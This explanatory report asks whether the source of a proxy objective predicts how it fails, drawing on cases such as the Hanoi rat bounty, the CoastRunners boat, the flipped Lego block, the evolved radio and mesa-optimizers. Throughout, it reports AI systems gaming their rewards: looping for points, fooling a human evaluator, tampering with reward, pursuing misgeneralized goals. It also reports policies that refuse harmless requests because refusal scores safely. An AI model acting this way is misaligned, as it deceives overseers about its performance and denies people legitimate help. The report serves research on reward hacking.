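# Whether the source of a proxy objective predicts how it fails

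## Proxy objectives, their four sources, and what it means to predict a failure

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal nobody can measure or reward directly. Schools that want students to learn reward test scores, and engineers who want useful behaviour from software train it on a numerical reward. Once people or machines work to raise the number, it often stops being a reliable measure of the goal. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described it in monetary policy in 1975.

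It is less clear what determines how a given proxy fails. One view is that each source produces a characteristic kind of failure, so a formula that an engineer wrote would fail differently from a model fitted to human judgments, an appetite that natural selection shaped or a target that a learning system set for itself. The opposing view is that the source matters little, and that failure depends on how strongly the optimizer pursues the proxy, how capable the optimizer is and how far circumstances have changed.

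### The Hanoi rat bounty

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that a single mechanism underlies proxy failure in many fields. They open with a case from colonial Vietnam. In the spring of 1902, French officials in Hanoi, afraid of bubonic plague, offered a reward for every dead rat. Deliveries grew exponentially, but the number of rats underground did not seem to fall. The heaps of corpses became a nuisance, so the officials began to pay for tails alone, and they opened the scheme to the general population at one cent a tail. Residents brought in thousands. People also began to notice live rats without tails, perhaps left alive to breed, and some residents farmed rats for the bounty. When the officials ended the programme, the breeders released their now worthless rats, and the rat population surged.

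The historian Michael Vann reconstructed the episode from the colonial archives. He told Franceschini, in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, that he started from about a hundred identical forms listing the number of rats killed each day from April to July 1902. The counts began at a few hundred, commonly reached 7,000 to 14,000 and passed 20,000 on the worst day. Vann says that besides the farms, officials found a network smuggling rodents into the city from all over Tonkin, the surrounding region, which John and colleagues don't mention. John and colleagues do describe the release of the rats at the end, which is missing from the short version Vann gave Franceschini.

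The true goal is whatever the proxy is meant to stand for, which in Hanoi was a smaller rat population. The proxy is the quantity that someone actually rewards, selects for or pursues in its place, in this case rat tails. The optimizer is the process or agent that changes behaviour to raise the proxy, and in Hanoi that was the residents. In machine learning, the optimizer is usually a training algorithm, which changes the behaviour of a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions. A language model, for example, is a policy that maps prompts to responses.

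The officials' use of a proxy was reasonable. John and colleagues point out that the officials could not run a continuous rat census, and that even a perfect census would not have shown them whom to pay. Nobody could have foreseen every consequence of every possible bounty. Anyone who must choose consistently between options also needs a single scale for ranking them.

John and colleagues use "failure" to mean that the proxy diverges from the goal, which need not amount to collapse. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a mild example. When the experimenters rewarded a model only for the format of its answers to questions about charts, a 4.7-fold gain in reward came with a 1.1-fold gain in accuracy. Overoptimization is a worse stage, at which the proxy keeps rising while the true goal falls.

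### Four sources

The source of a proxy is whoever or whatever produced it. The simplest source is a human author. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the walker, a simulated two-legged robot. Its designers wrote a reward by hand that adds points for staying up and moving forward and subtracts points for control effort. The true goal is a robot that walks well, and the proxy is the total number of points.

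A proxy can also come from a model fitted to data. People compare pairs of outputs and mark the one they prefer, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences, which lets it score outputs nobody has compared. (Yu and colleagues use "reward model" for every kind of reward, including the walker's formula. The narrower sense, a model trained on human or machine judgments to score outputs, is more useful for comparing sources.) The judgments may also come from a language model. Since a language model can also write a reward formula as program code, a short, readable rule does not always have a human author, so it helps to distinguish a proxy's source from its format.

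Natural selection is the third source. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) notes that evolutionary biologists have to explain why desires for food and play seem hardwired although they bear only indirectly on genetic fitness. The desire is the proxy, the animal that acts on it is the optimizer, and reproductive fitness serves as the true goal, though no one intended it. John and colleagues defend attributing goals in cases such as a peahen that chooses mates as if to improve her offspring's fitness. They argue that this is a simple way to explain the behaviour and implies nothing about what the bird has in mind.

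Finally, the optimizer can set the proxy for itself. In *TTRL* (2025), a language model answers the same question many times without an answer key. Each sample earns a reward of 1 if it matches the most frequent answer and 0 otherwise. Engineers wrote this voting rule, but the model being trained produces the target for each question. The true goal is a correct answer, and the proxy is agreement with the model's own most frequent answer.

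### Two things called "learned"

A learned reward model sits outside the policy and supplies its training signal. People also use "learned" for a trained-in goal, which is inside the policy. The policy comes to pursue this goal through training, and the goal may differ from the reward the policy was trained on.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, illustrate this with a simulated mouse in a maze. The mouse is rewarded for reaching the cheese, which in training is usually in the top-left corner. A mouse that always runs to the corner collects almost the full reward, so ordinary training may well produce that behaviour. When the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse still navigates the maze competently, but it goes to the corner. The reward in this example is correct, although Abdel Sadek and colleagues' term for the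 corner, a "proxy goal", could suggest otherwise. They write only that the policy behaves "as if" it were pursuing the corner, because an observer can see only its behaviour.

*AI Deception* (2025) illustrates the same distinction with two students. One copies homework because copying earns a good grade. The other has come to want an A+ for its own sake and cheats on the final to get it. The difference shows when the outside incentive disappears, because the second student still wants the A+.

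Although a trained-in goal and a reward model are both called proxies, the trained-in goal is therefore more like an evolved drive. Training and evolution each select for one thing, but the policy or creature they shape ends up pursuing another.

### Several sources in one system

The proxy objective in a real system rarely has only one source. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline, built largely at Meta, to make language models better at following complicated instructions. Human experts wrote prompts and, for each prompt, a rubric, which is a list of up to 20 criteria that a grader can check separately. Experts cannot write rubrics for a whole training set, so the team trained a model on a small number of expert rubrics and had it generate the rest. They fine-tuned another language model on human judgments of whether responses met their criteria, and used it as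 the verifier, the program or model that decides whether an output is correct. Other verifiers are plain rules, such as a script that runs unit tests on code.

Training then adjusts the policy $\pi_\theta$ to maximize

$$\mathcal{J}(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(q,o,r)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right).$$

$R$ is the reward for response $o$ to prompt $q$ under rubric $r$. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities over responses have moved from those of a reference policy, usually the model before this training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized.

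Asking whether a proxy is hand-written or learned makes most sense one layer at a time, since a whole system may have no single answer. Here, the experts' idea of a good answer is a human product, the generated rubrics imitate it, and the verifier's reading of those rubrics comes from a separate fit to data. The policy may also acquire a goal of its own in training. If a rubric leaves out something that matters, the mistake may be the expert's or the generator's, but passing a response that breaks a listed criterion is the verifier's mistake. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a smaller stack on part of the same benchmark: 402 prompts with an average of 7.44 expert-curated criteria each, a Gemini model to apply them, and a small Qwen model as the policy. That stack has no rubric generator, which removes one possible source of error.

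### Pressure, capability, shift and error

Four other conditions could explain a proxy's failure instead of its source. The first is optimization pressure, which is how strongly training or reward selects for behaviour that scores well on the proxy. Researchers measure it by the number of samples from which they pick the best, by the number of training steps, or by the distance $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ in the formula above. In Hanoi, a larger bounty would have increased the pressure.

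Capability is the range of behaviours that the optimizer can find and carry out. If the bounty had been on an animal that nobody could breed in captivity, there would have been no farms, whatever the price. Pressure and capability can vary separately. For example, a weak policy may train for a long time and never find the trick that a stronger one finds early.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a proxy formed and those in which it is used. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define it precisely for the mouse. A maze layout is *distinguishing* if some policy that is ideal for reaching the corner falls short of the best attainable cheese reward by more than a constant $C$. In a non-distinguishing layout, every policy that is ideal for the corner is also ideal for the cheese. Training draws distinguishing layouts with probability $\alpha$, and deployment draws them with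 a higher probability $\beta$ (not the $\beta$ of the training formula). The dangerous case has $\alpha$ near zero and $\beta$ near one. Pressure on a proxy can also create the conditions in which the proxy misleads. John and colleagues stress that rat farms appeared in Hanoi because of the bounty.

A proxy's error structure is where its errors lie, whether they are false positives or false negatives, and how they depend on the behaviour being scored. A false positive is a bad output that the proxy accepts, like the tail of a rat that is still alive. A false negative is a good output that it rejects, like a rat killed in the sewer whose tail no one retrieves. The number of errors alone is a poor guide to how a proxy will fail, because some errors can be produced deliberately and others can't. Residents can't cause a clerk's occasional miscounts, but they can cut the tails off living rats.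 An exploitable error is a false positive that the policy can trigger often enough for training to reinforce the behaviour that triggers it.

An experiment in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why "often enough" belongs in the definition. The experimenters planted known biases in the reward, such as a preference for certain words or for responses that praise themselves, and tested eight combinations of dataset and bias. Alongside the biased score they tracked a clean one as an oracle reward, which is an independent, more trusted measure of what happens to the true goal while training optimises the proxy. Where the policy exploited the bias, the biased reward kept rising while the clean one stalled or fell. In two of the eight combinations, the policy did not exploit the bias. The experimenters suspect that the triggering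 behaviour was so rare on those datasets that the policy had not yet encountered it, but they did not test this with longer runs. If they are right, the proxy contained the error from the start, but the policy could not exploit it within that amount of training.

### Four grades of prediction

"The source predicts how a proxy fails" could mean several things of quite different strength.

The weakest claim is about whether a proxy fails at all, and even this depends on how failure is defined. A 2022 definition counts a proxy as hackable if, for some pair of policies, the one that is worse by the true goal scores higher on the proxy. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) objects that hackability in this sense leaves open whether the policy that training actually produces does harm or good. Knowing a proxy's source might therefore help us predict whether it has errors but help little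 in predicting the damage they cause.

A prediction can also be about when a failure will start. In the experiment with planted biases, the runs that developed hacking varied a great deal in when it began and how fast the biased reward grew afterwards. Someone who knew only that all these runs would go wrong would not know when to stop training.

A prediction can also concern the form of the failure. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* separates policies that refuse harmless or ambiguous requests, because the reward makes refusal the safer choice, from policies that settle on one high-scoring template whatever the input. Claims about form are the most prone to circular reasoning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) observes that "reward hacking" covers distinct mechanisms, including the exploitation of learned rewards, the exploitation of test suites and neglect of qualities that nobody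 measures. The label "exploitation of a learned reward" already includes the source, so anyone who sorts cases under such labels will find that source predicts form perfectly, but only by definition. The description of the form must therefore make sense without reference to the proxy's source.

The most useful grade of prediction is about which repair will work. If the Hanoi officials had gone back to paying for whole rat corpses, people would have stopped cutting the tails off live rats, but they could still have turned in farmed or smuggled ones. He et al. added criteria to their rubrics to discourage reward hacking. That is a natural remedy if the rubric has a gap, but a doubtful one if the verifier misreads the criteria already there.

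### Does the source add anything?

The two views part on a conditional question. Suppose someone already knows the pressure, the capability, the shift and the error structure in a given case. Does naming the source then improve the prediction? Write $K$ for those four conditions, $S$ for the source and $F$ for the failure at whichever grade is in question. The source adds nothing if

$$P(F \mid K, S) = P(F \mid K).$$

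The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this relation screening off, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) describes two causal structures that typically produce it. The first is a chain. Unprotected sex causes AIDS only through HIV infection, so among people who already have the virus, how they caught it makes no difference to their chance of AIDS. The second is a common cause. A drop in atmospheric pressure causes both a falling barometer and storms, so someone who already knows the pressure learns nothing more about the chance of a storm from the barometer.

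The source of a proxy could cause its failures through the errors it introduces. People who write rules tend to leave things out, the omissions give the proxy its particular false positives, and the false positives produce the failure. If so, replacing a hand-written proxy with a learned one would change what goes wrong. Alternatively, the task could be a common cause of both the source and the failure. Perhaps engineers write rewards by hand for simulated robots and fit reward models for chatbots, and chatbots happen to be the more capable policies. Hand-written and learned proxies would then have different records of failure because the task determined both the choice of proxy and the capability of the policy, and swapping one source for the other on the same task would not change how the policy fails.

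The equation holds in both stories, so we can't use it to tell them apart. Statistics alone generally cannot show whether a variable is a mediator or a confounder, as Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024) explain for health research in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*. For example, diet may be a mediator that carries the effect of social status on heart disease, and age may be a confounder that causes both Alzheimer's disease and death. The best evidence is an experiment that changes only the source and keeps the task, policy and amount of training fixed.

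A tally of failures by source does not meet the test either, even if it is lopsided. Medicine has the same problem with new markers of disease. *Blood-based biomarkers and major adverse cardiac events after percutaneous coronary intervention* warns that a marker may be strongly associated with heart trouble and still add nothing to a model that already includes age, diabetes and kidney function. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* sets out the right comparison, which is between a prediction from the established factors and one from those factors plus the new marker.

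The test is meaningful only if "error structure" means what someone could find out before the failure, such as estimated rates of false positives and false negatives and how readily the policy produces the triggers. If it meant a complete list of every output that the proxy misjudges, hardly anything could add to it, and the source would be irrelevant almost by definition. Engineers often do not know even the estimates, so the question is worth asking twice, once with error structure among the known conditions and once with only pressure, capability and shift. A source that helps only in the second case would still be worth knowing, as an easily obtained hint about errors that nobody has measured yet.

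## The case that the source shapes the failure

An engineer who forgets a condition leaves a gap in the rule. A model fitted to human comparisons has little data to guide it when it scores outputs unlike any that people compared. In both cases, how the proxy is made determines where its errors lie. An optimizer raises the score in any way it can find, so training tends to lead to behavior that the proxy scores too high. If this is right, the source of a proxy should be a good guide to how it will fail.

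*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives a name to the error at each point. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$, the *proxy gap* is

$$\Delta(x,y) = r^{\star}(x,y) - \tilde{r}(x,y),$$

where $r^{\star}$ is the output's value by the true goal and $\tilde{r}$ is its score on the proxy. A negative gap means that the proxy overrates the output. Training makes high-scoring outputs more common, and those include the overrated ones.

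Nobody can observe $r^{\star}$ directly, so nobody knows $\Delta$ completely. Supporters of the source view claim that engineers can infer its rough shape from the proxy's source, which they usually know before training starts.

### What each source should get wrong

A written rule applies one formula everywhere, so whatever its author left out is missing in every situation. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use a cleaning robot to show when this matters. The owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, so the true values are $[1,1,1]$. If the rule rewards the attic and the bedroom, $[1,1,0]$, a choice that scores higher is never worse for the owner. If it rewards only the attic, $[1,0,0]$, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning both other rooms, even though the owner would rather have the two rooms clean.

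Ignoring differences in value carries a similar risk. The rule $[1,1,1]$ is safe when the true values are $[1,1.5,2]$. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the rule wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom together, with a true value of 2.5, above the kitchen alone. Roughly, an omission is harmless if everything left out does not together outweigh any single thing the rule includes. An author can't check this for considerations they never thought of. Hand-written proxies should therefore fail because a consideration is missing or underweighted, and more training should not fix this.

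A fitted model should have less regular errors. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a learned reward into two parts,

$$r(x,z) = \alpha\, q(x,z) + (1-\alpha)\, s(x,z),$$

where $z$ is the output, $q$ is its true acceptability and $s$ is a feature that the preference data happened to reward but that has no real tie to acceptability. The weight $\alpha$ measures how well the reward is aligned. Suppose $\alpha = 0.6$. A good answer with $q = 0.9$ and $s = 0.1$ scores 0.58, and a worse one with $q = 0.5$ and $s = 0.8$ scores 0.62. If $s$ barely varied among the answers that people compared, the reward model would have looked accurate on them. Training then produces answers in which $s$ varies a great deal.

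On this account, a learned proxy should fail worse as the policy moves away from the outputs in the data. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) builds on a definition with the same implication. The definition requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward only on a reference policy's behavior. On other behavior the two may diverge without limit, and strong optimization may lead a policy to the behavior where they diverge.

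Besides suffering from thin data, a learned proxy inherits the mistakes of its judges. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a simulated robot hand that was trained with human feedback to grasp an object. It learned to hover between the camera and the object, which fooled the human evaluator. More feedback from the same camera angle would not have helped. Proxies learned from demonstrations instead of judgments have a further problem. Yu and colleagues point out that several rewards can explain the same expert behaviour, so the data alone cannot identify the right one.

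*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains evolved drives in terms of computation. Food, community and mating were correlated with survival and reproduction in the ancestral environment, and a person can pursue them without working out why they help. A child without such drives would have to realise that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Early humans also couldn't infer from their senses that DNA existed, so a direct desire to spread their genes would have required an inborn model of DNA.

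Selection tends to remove drives that regularly failed under ancestral conditions. Errors in the remaining drives should therefore show up when conditions change, even if nobody pursues those drives any harder than before. Hubinger and colleagues give the decision not to have children as a possible example. They also warn that they don't expect their comparison between evolution and machine learning to survive intense scrutiny.

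A standard that the optimizer sets for itself should share the optimizer's mistakes. *TTRL* uses a voting scheme that rewards a model for giving its own most frequent answer. Suppose the model gives a particular wrong answer in 60 percent of its samples and the right one in 30 percent. The vote then rewards only the wrong answer, so training pushes the model further towards its mistake. The model can fail this way without searching for a loophole or moving away from familiar outputs, because the proxy is wrong on the same questions that the model already gets wrong.

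The contrast between written and fitted proxies is the weakest part of the argument. Someone who writes a rule also works from a sample, the behaviours they imagined while writing it, and the rule may fail outside that sample much as a reward model fails outside its data. The definition Liu and colleagues use covers both cases. The remaining difference is that anyone can read a written rule and look for the missing term, while a reward model's errors are spread across its parameters and can't simply be read off.

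### Three kinds of mistake in a written rule

The explanation "the author overlooked something" is too vague to predict much. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of error and illustrates them with road traffic.

*Misweighting* means the proxy contains the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance. Suppose the true goal combines short commutes with gentle acceleration, which reduces carbon emissions. Optimizing a proxy that gives gentle acceleration too little weight will lead to excessive emissions.

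An *ontological* error occurs when the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same concept. For example, congestion can be measured by commute time or by average speed, but improving one can worsen the other where cars merge onto a highway. Holding a few cars on the ramp keeps the many cars already on the highway moving, so average speed rises, but the people on the ramp are stuck and the average commute gets longer.

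A *scope* error occurs when the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. If a city monitors speed only on its highways, it may push congestion onto local streets.

These descriptions avoid circularity because none of them depends on who made the proxy. But learned proxies could contain all three kinds of error. A reward model might give politeness too much weight against accuracy, treat length as thoroughness, or be trained only on judgments of short conversations. Pan and colleagues tested nine proxies, and the true reward fell for one of the four misweighted proxies, three of the four ontological ones and the single scope one. Nine proxies are too few to rank the kinds of error, and because the researchers wrote them all themselves, the results cannot show whether learned proxies have a different mix.

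### A boat, a block and a radio

A well-known failure of a hand-written proxy comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the team trained an agent on the game's score, assuming it would reflect the goal of finishing the race. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

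Krakovna and colleagues trace this to badly designed *reward shaping*, the practice of giving rewards on the way to a goal to make learning easier. Such rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are *potential-based*. Discounting aside, a potential-based reward equals the change in some measure of progress, so a loop that returns to its starting point earns nothing overall. The rewards for hitting targets in CoastRunners were not potential-based, because the boat could earn them again on every lap.

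The case fits the expected pattern for a written rule, because the score left out progress around the course. But OpenAI took the score from a game made for people, and OpenAI notes that the vast majority of people would try to complete the course, so the gap mattered much less when people played. The source explains why the gap existed, but it led to a failure partly because the player changed.

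In Krakovna and colleagues' second example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks. A fuller rule would also have required the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. As with the boat, the designers rewarded something that normally accompanies success and left out the conditions that make it a sign of success.

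The third case is an electronic circuit. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal, from ten transistors on a reconfigurable board. An evolutionary algorithm tried out populations of circuits in physical hardware and bred from those that scored best. The target frequency $f_{\text{target}}$ was 25 kHz, and the fitness function was

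$$\text{fitness} = \begin{cases} a + k\,\dfrac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\left(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\right) & \text{if } f > 60\ \text{Hz}\\[4pt] a & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $a$ is the strength of the output, $f$ is its average frequency, $k$ is a constant, and the ratio of the lowest to the highest sampled frequency rewards steadiness.

The term $a$ was a deliberate compromise. In preliminary experiments Layzell had rewarded only oscillation, but transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so evolution had nothing to build on. He therefore rewarded a strong output even if it was only noise. In 10 of 20 runs the circuits became successful oscillators, within 1 percent of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored highly without oscillating stably. They seem to have become radio receivers, using the printed circuit board's tracks as an aerial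 and amplifying signals from nearby PCs. The experimenters measured each circuit for only 2 milliseconds, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to earn good scores.

The radio belongs with the boat and the block because its proxy was a formula that a person wrote. People easily mistake it for a case of an evolved proxy because an evolutionary algorithm built the circuit, but that algorithm was the optimizer. Nothing inside the circuits corresponded to an evolved drive such as hunger, so the case is not evidence about how evolved drives fail.

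The radio example also shows the limits of predicting failure from the source. The same hand-written formula produced both receivers that were scored as oscillators and real oscillators, some of which stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. The radio could not have appeared in a simulation without radio waves, even with the same fitness function. The formula's tolerance of noise made some kind of cheat possible, but the hardware and surroundings determined which one.

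### Objectives outside and inside the policy

Researchers have drawn other distinctions that resemble a division by source, the most influential of which comes from Hubinger and colleagues. They use "optimizer" more narrowly than this report usually does, to mean a system that internally searches through options for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer by this standard because its designer did the searching.

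A learning algorithm such as gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network step by step to improve its score, does count. Hubinger and colleagues call it the *base optimizer* and its criterion the *base objective*. If the network it produces also carries out a search of its own, the network is a *mesa-optimizer* (from the Greek for "below"), and the goal of its search is the *mesa-objective*. On the assumption that the network acts optimally by its own objective, the relation between the two is

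$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}\left(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_{\theta})\right), \qquad \pi_{\theta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\left(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right).$$

Training chooses the parameters $\theta$ by scoring the behaviour $\pi_\theta$ they produce. The mesa-objective affects that choice only through behaviour, so training can't distinguish between two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behaviour. For example, the simulated mouse that Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe could earn almost the same reward in training by seeking either the corner or the cheese.

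Hubinger and colleagues derive more specific failures from this. A cleaning robot whose mesa-objective is to sweep dusty floors would do well in training but, given the chance, would scatter the dust and sweep it up again. A robot that wants dust in its vacuum cleaner might empty a potted plant. Cleaning is a side effect of the first robot's objective and a means to the second's. The form of each predicted failure depends on how the trained-in goal is related to the reward. Both examples are thought experiments, however, and Hubinger and colleagues say that no complete theory explains when such mismatches will arise.

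The distinction between base objectives and mesa-objectives only partly matches the four sources. Hubinger and colleagues note that practitioners may specify a base objective directly or train a model for it, so hand-written and learned rewards are both base objectives. An evolved drive is a mesa-objective, with reproductive fitness as the base objective. The majority vote in *TTRL* is a base objective because training maximizes it, although the policy supplies the targets.

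Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, divide failures by whether the feedback is correct. In *specification gaming* the feedback is incorrect, and the behaviour that scores best is not what the designers want. In *goal misgeneralization* the feedback is correct but fits more than one goal, and the system competently pursues the wrong one in new situations. They distinguish the ideal objective the designers have in mind, the design objective they use, and the revealed objective that best describes the system's behaviour. In specification gaming the design objective differs from the ideal one, while in goal misgeneralization the revealed objective differs from the design one. Unlike Hubinger and colleagues, they don't require the system to search internally or represent a goal.

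This scheme also groups written and learned rewards together. Krakovna and colleagues count the robot hand that fooled its evaluator as specification gaming, alongside the boat and the block. *Goal Misgeneralization* includes a case that is hard to classify even with only two categories. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice when asked about stealing from a grocery store, and either kind of failure could have produced that answer. The model may have seen few harmful questions in training and learned to be informative whatever the request, which would be goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told its labelers to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, so they may have preferred such answers, in which case the feedback was at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the labelers had disagreed with one another, and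 Shah and colleagues leave the case open.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both faults can also occur together, since designers may specify a goal imperfectly and the system may then generalize it badly. Writers disagree about how to classify some behaviours. That paper treats reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that produces its reward, as a possible kind of goal misgeneralization, whereas Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking. More basically, Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not predict which goal will emerge from training. It establishes only that training could produce either the intended goal or another one.

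### What a catalogue of failures can show

Much of the evidence for characteristic failures comes from collected examples. By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 from existing lists and from contributors. An earlier post that introduced the collection, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, says that the category refers to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". This rule suits a list that explains the problem to newcomers, but it makes the list a poor sample because it includes dramatic failures, such as a boat on fire, and excludes minor ones, such as a robot that walks slightly worse than it should. Attention also affects what people send in. A comment in a discussion of that post reports a number of new submissions after a burst of publicity.

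A catalogue can at best show how often each source appears among reported failures. With $S$ for the source and $F$ for failure,

$$P(S \mid F, \text{reported}) \propto P(\text{reported} \mid F, S)\; P(F \mid S)\; P(S).$$

The source view is a claim about failure rates, but the number of failures in a catalogue also depends on how often each source is used. Suppose engineers use hand-written rewards in 900 projects and learned ones in 100, and 5 percent of each fail. If people report every failure, the catalogue will contain 45 hand-written cases and 5 learned ones, although the two sources are equally reliable. The same is true of any particular form of failure, such as going in circles for points. Published demonstrations are also weak evidence of failure rates. Shah and colleagues say that they designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralization, and that the examples therefore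 reveal little about how likely it is.

Defenders of the source view can reply that their argument starts from how people make proxies and does not depend on counting cases. The cases show that the steps in the argument really occur. The boat case alone shows that an optimizer can find a gap in a written score, and we can identify that gap exactly. Part of the objection also does not apply to Pan and colleagues' experiment, because they reported both the five proxies for which the true reward fell and the four for which it did not.

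This reply is sound, but it shows only that a given source can produce a certain kind of failure. To show that the failure is characteristic of that source, the reply's defenders would need evidence that it is rarer when the proxy comes from somewhere else. Predictions made before training would be stronger evidence than explanations made afterward. After any written rule fails, someone can point to a consideration that its author overlooked, so the claim that written rules fail through omissions risks being true whatever happens.

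In the post that described the boat, OpenAI suggested that engineers might avoid such failures by learning rewards from human feedback or from many similar games. It also warned that a neural network used this way could have "unnatural" regions of high reward that match no reasonable goal. Two years later, as Pan and colleagues recount, Ibarz and colleagues (2018) found Atari agents that earned high scores from a frozen learned reward while doing badly at the actual game. Learned rewards did have regions where the score was badly wrong, as OpenAI had warned, but this doesn't establish that they fail differently from hand-written ones. Skalse and colleagues cite both the Atari result and Pan and colleagues' hand-written proxies as examples of the same curve, in which the true reward first rises with the proxy and then collapses while the proxy continues to climb.

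## The case that pressure, capability and shift decide

People who think the source matters little see the curve that hand-written and learned rewards share as a sign of a common cause. They can point to a theory that draws on many fields and to several mathematical results in which the source does not appear.

### One mechanism for schools, brains and software

John and colleagues offer the broadest version of the theory, which describes every case in four terms. The *regulator* is the part of a system that pursues a goal by giving feedback. The *goal* is the state it seeks to bring about, the *agents* are whatever the feedback acts on, and the *proxy* is the property of the agents that determines the feedback. In Hanoi, the regulator was the colonial government and the agents were the residents. In education, the regulator is a government that rewards teachers for their pupils' test scores.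 The terms also fit peahens that choose peacocks by their tails, a brain that strengthens habits according to their dopamine signals, and a training system that favours strategies with a high score.

An agent in this sense doesn't have to want anything. Teachers respond to incentives, but a training system keeps some strategies and discards others. The word "agent" therefore covers both the optimizer, as in Hanoi, and the behaviours an optimizer selects from. John and colleagues think this difference doesn't affect the outcome. Even random variation will eventually produce whatever raises the proxy most efficiently, and selection will then favour it, even though nobody intended to cheat.

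They propose that two conditions together create pressure towards failure. First, feedback that depends on the proxy must have consequences for the agents. Second, the system must be complex enough that some ways of raising the proxy partly bypass the goal. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores can explain fractions well, which helps both the scores and the pupils' understanding. Drilling last year's questions helps mainly the scores, and encouraging a shy pupil to ask questions may help only the understanding. The government wants more good explanation, but drilling may be easier, in which case the teacher will do more of it and perhaps spend less time on the shy pupil.

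In this theory, pressure, capability and shift all contribute to proxy failure. Higher stakes increase pressure. Capability matters because, as the commentator Moldoveanu suggested, agents usually see more of their task than the regulator does and spend more time and thought on it. John and colleagues agree that this is often true, but insist that proxies can fail without sophisticated agents. Shift matters because a proxy can reflect only a limited set of environments, while the possible future environments are unlimited. Even random change should therefore weaken the proxy's connection with the goal. Optimization makes this worse by steering towards environments where the connection is weak.

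John and colleagues retell an apocryphal story about a Soviet nail factory. The factory made millions of flimsy nails when the Central Committee rewarded it for the number of nails, and a single immense nail when the committee rewarded weight instead. The same committee set both targets, so the source can't explain why the results differed. A defender of the source view could answer that both rules failed because they left out usefulness, which is how that view expects written rules to fail. The source might then predict that a rule will leave something out, but predicting the giant nail would still require knowing that the rule rewarded weight.

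The theory allows that some proxies will not fail under pressure. A firm whose internal targets drift too far from profit may go bankrupt, which gives managers a reason to correct them. Some measures stay informative even as everyone's scores inflate, and others are hard to fake because the goal directly causes them. John and colleagues acknowledge that the link they propose between complexity and failure still needs rigorous testing. Existing formal models are specific to their fields, and it is unclear what one of the general mechanism would look like.

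### Objections to a single mechanism

Twenty commentaries appeared with the article, and several questioned its scope. Kapeller and colleagues pointed out that a proxy can fail for reasons other than its pursuit. Universities, for example, may count researchers' public appearances to measure their benefit to society. The count may be a poor measure even if no researcher tries to raise it.

John and colleagues accepted the point and distinguished *open* proxy failures, in which the proxy is poor for reasons unrelated to optimization, from *closed* ones, in which optimization makes the proxy worse. Their original theory covered only closed failures. Relying more heavily on the proxy may help in an open failure but tends to aggravate a closed one.

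This concession limits how much pressure can explain. If a measure was already poor before anyone pursued it, it is natural to look for the cause in how it was made. Many real failures probably combine an initial defect with later deterioration, and the theory addresses only the deterioration.

Other commentators questioned the choice of goal. Nonacs argued that a peahen's true goal is the fitness of her offspring, which depends on the proxy because sons with attractive tails find mates. On this view, a showy tail may not be a failure. Another commentator blamed the trouble in Hanoi on the impossible goal of recreating France in Vietnam, and saw the rat count as a symptom of that goal.

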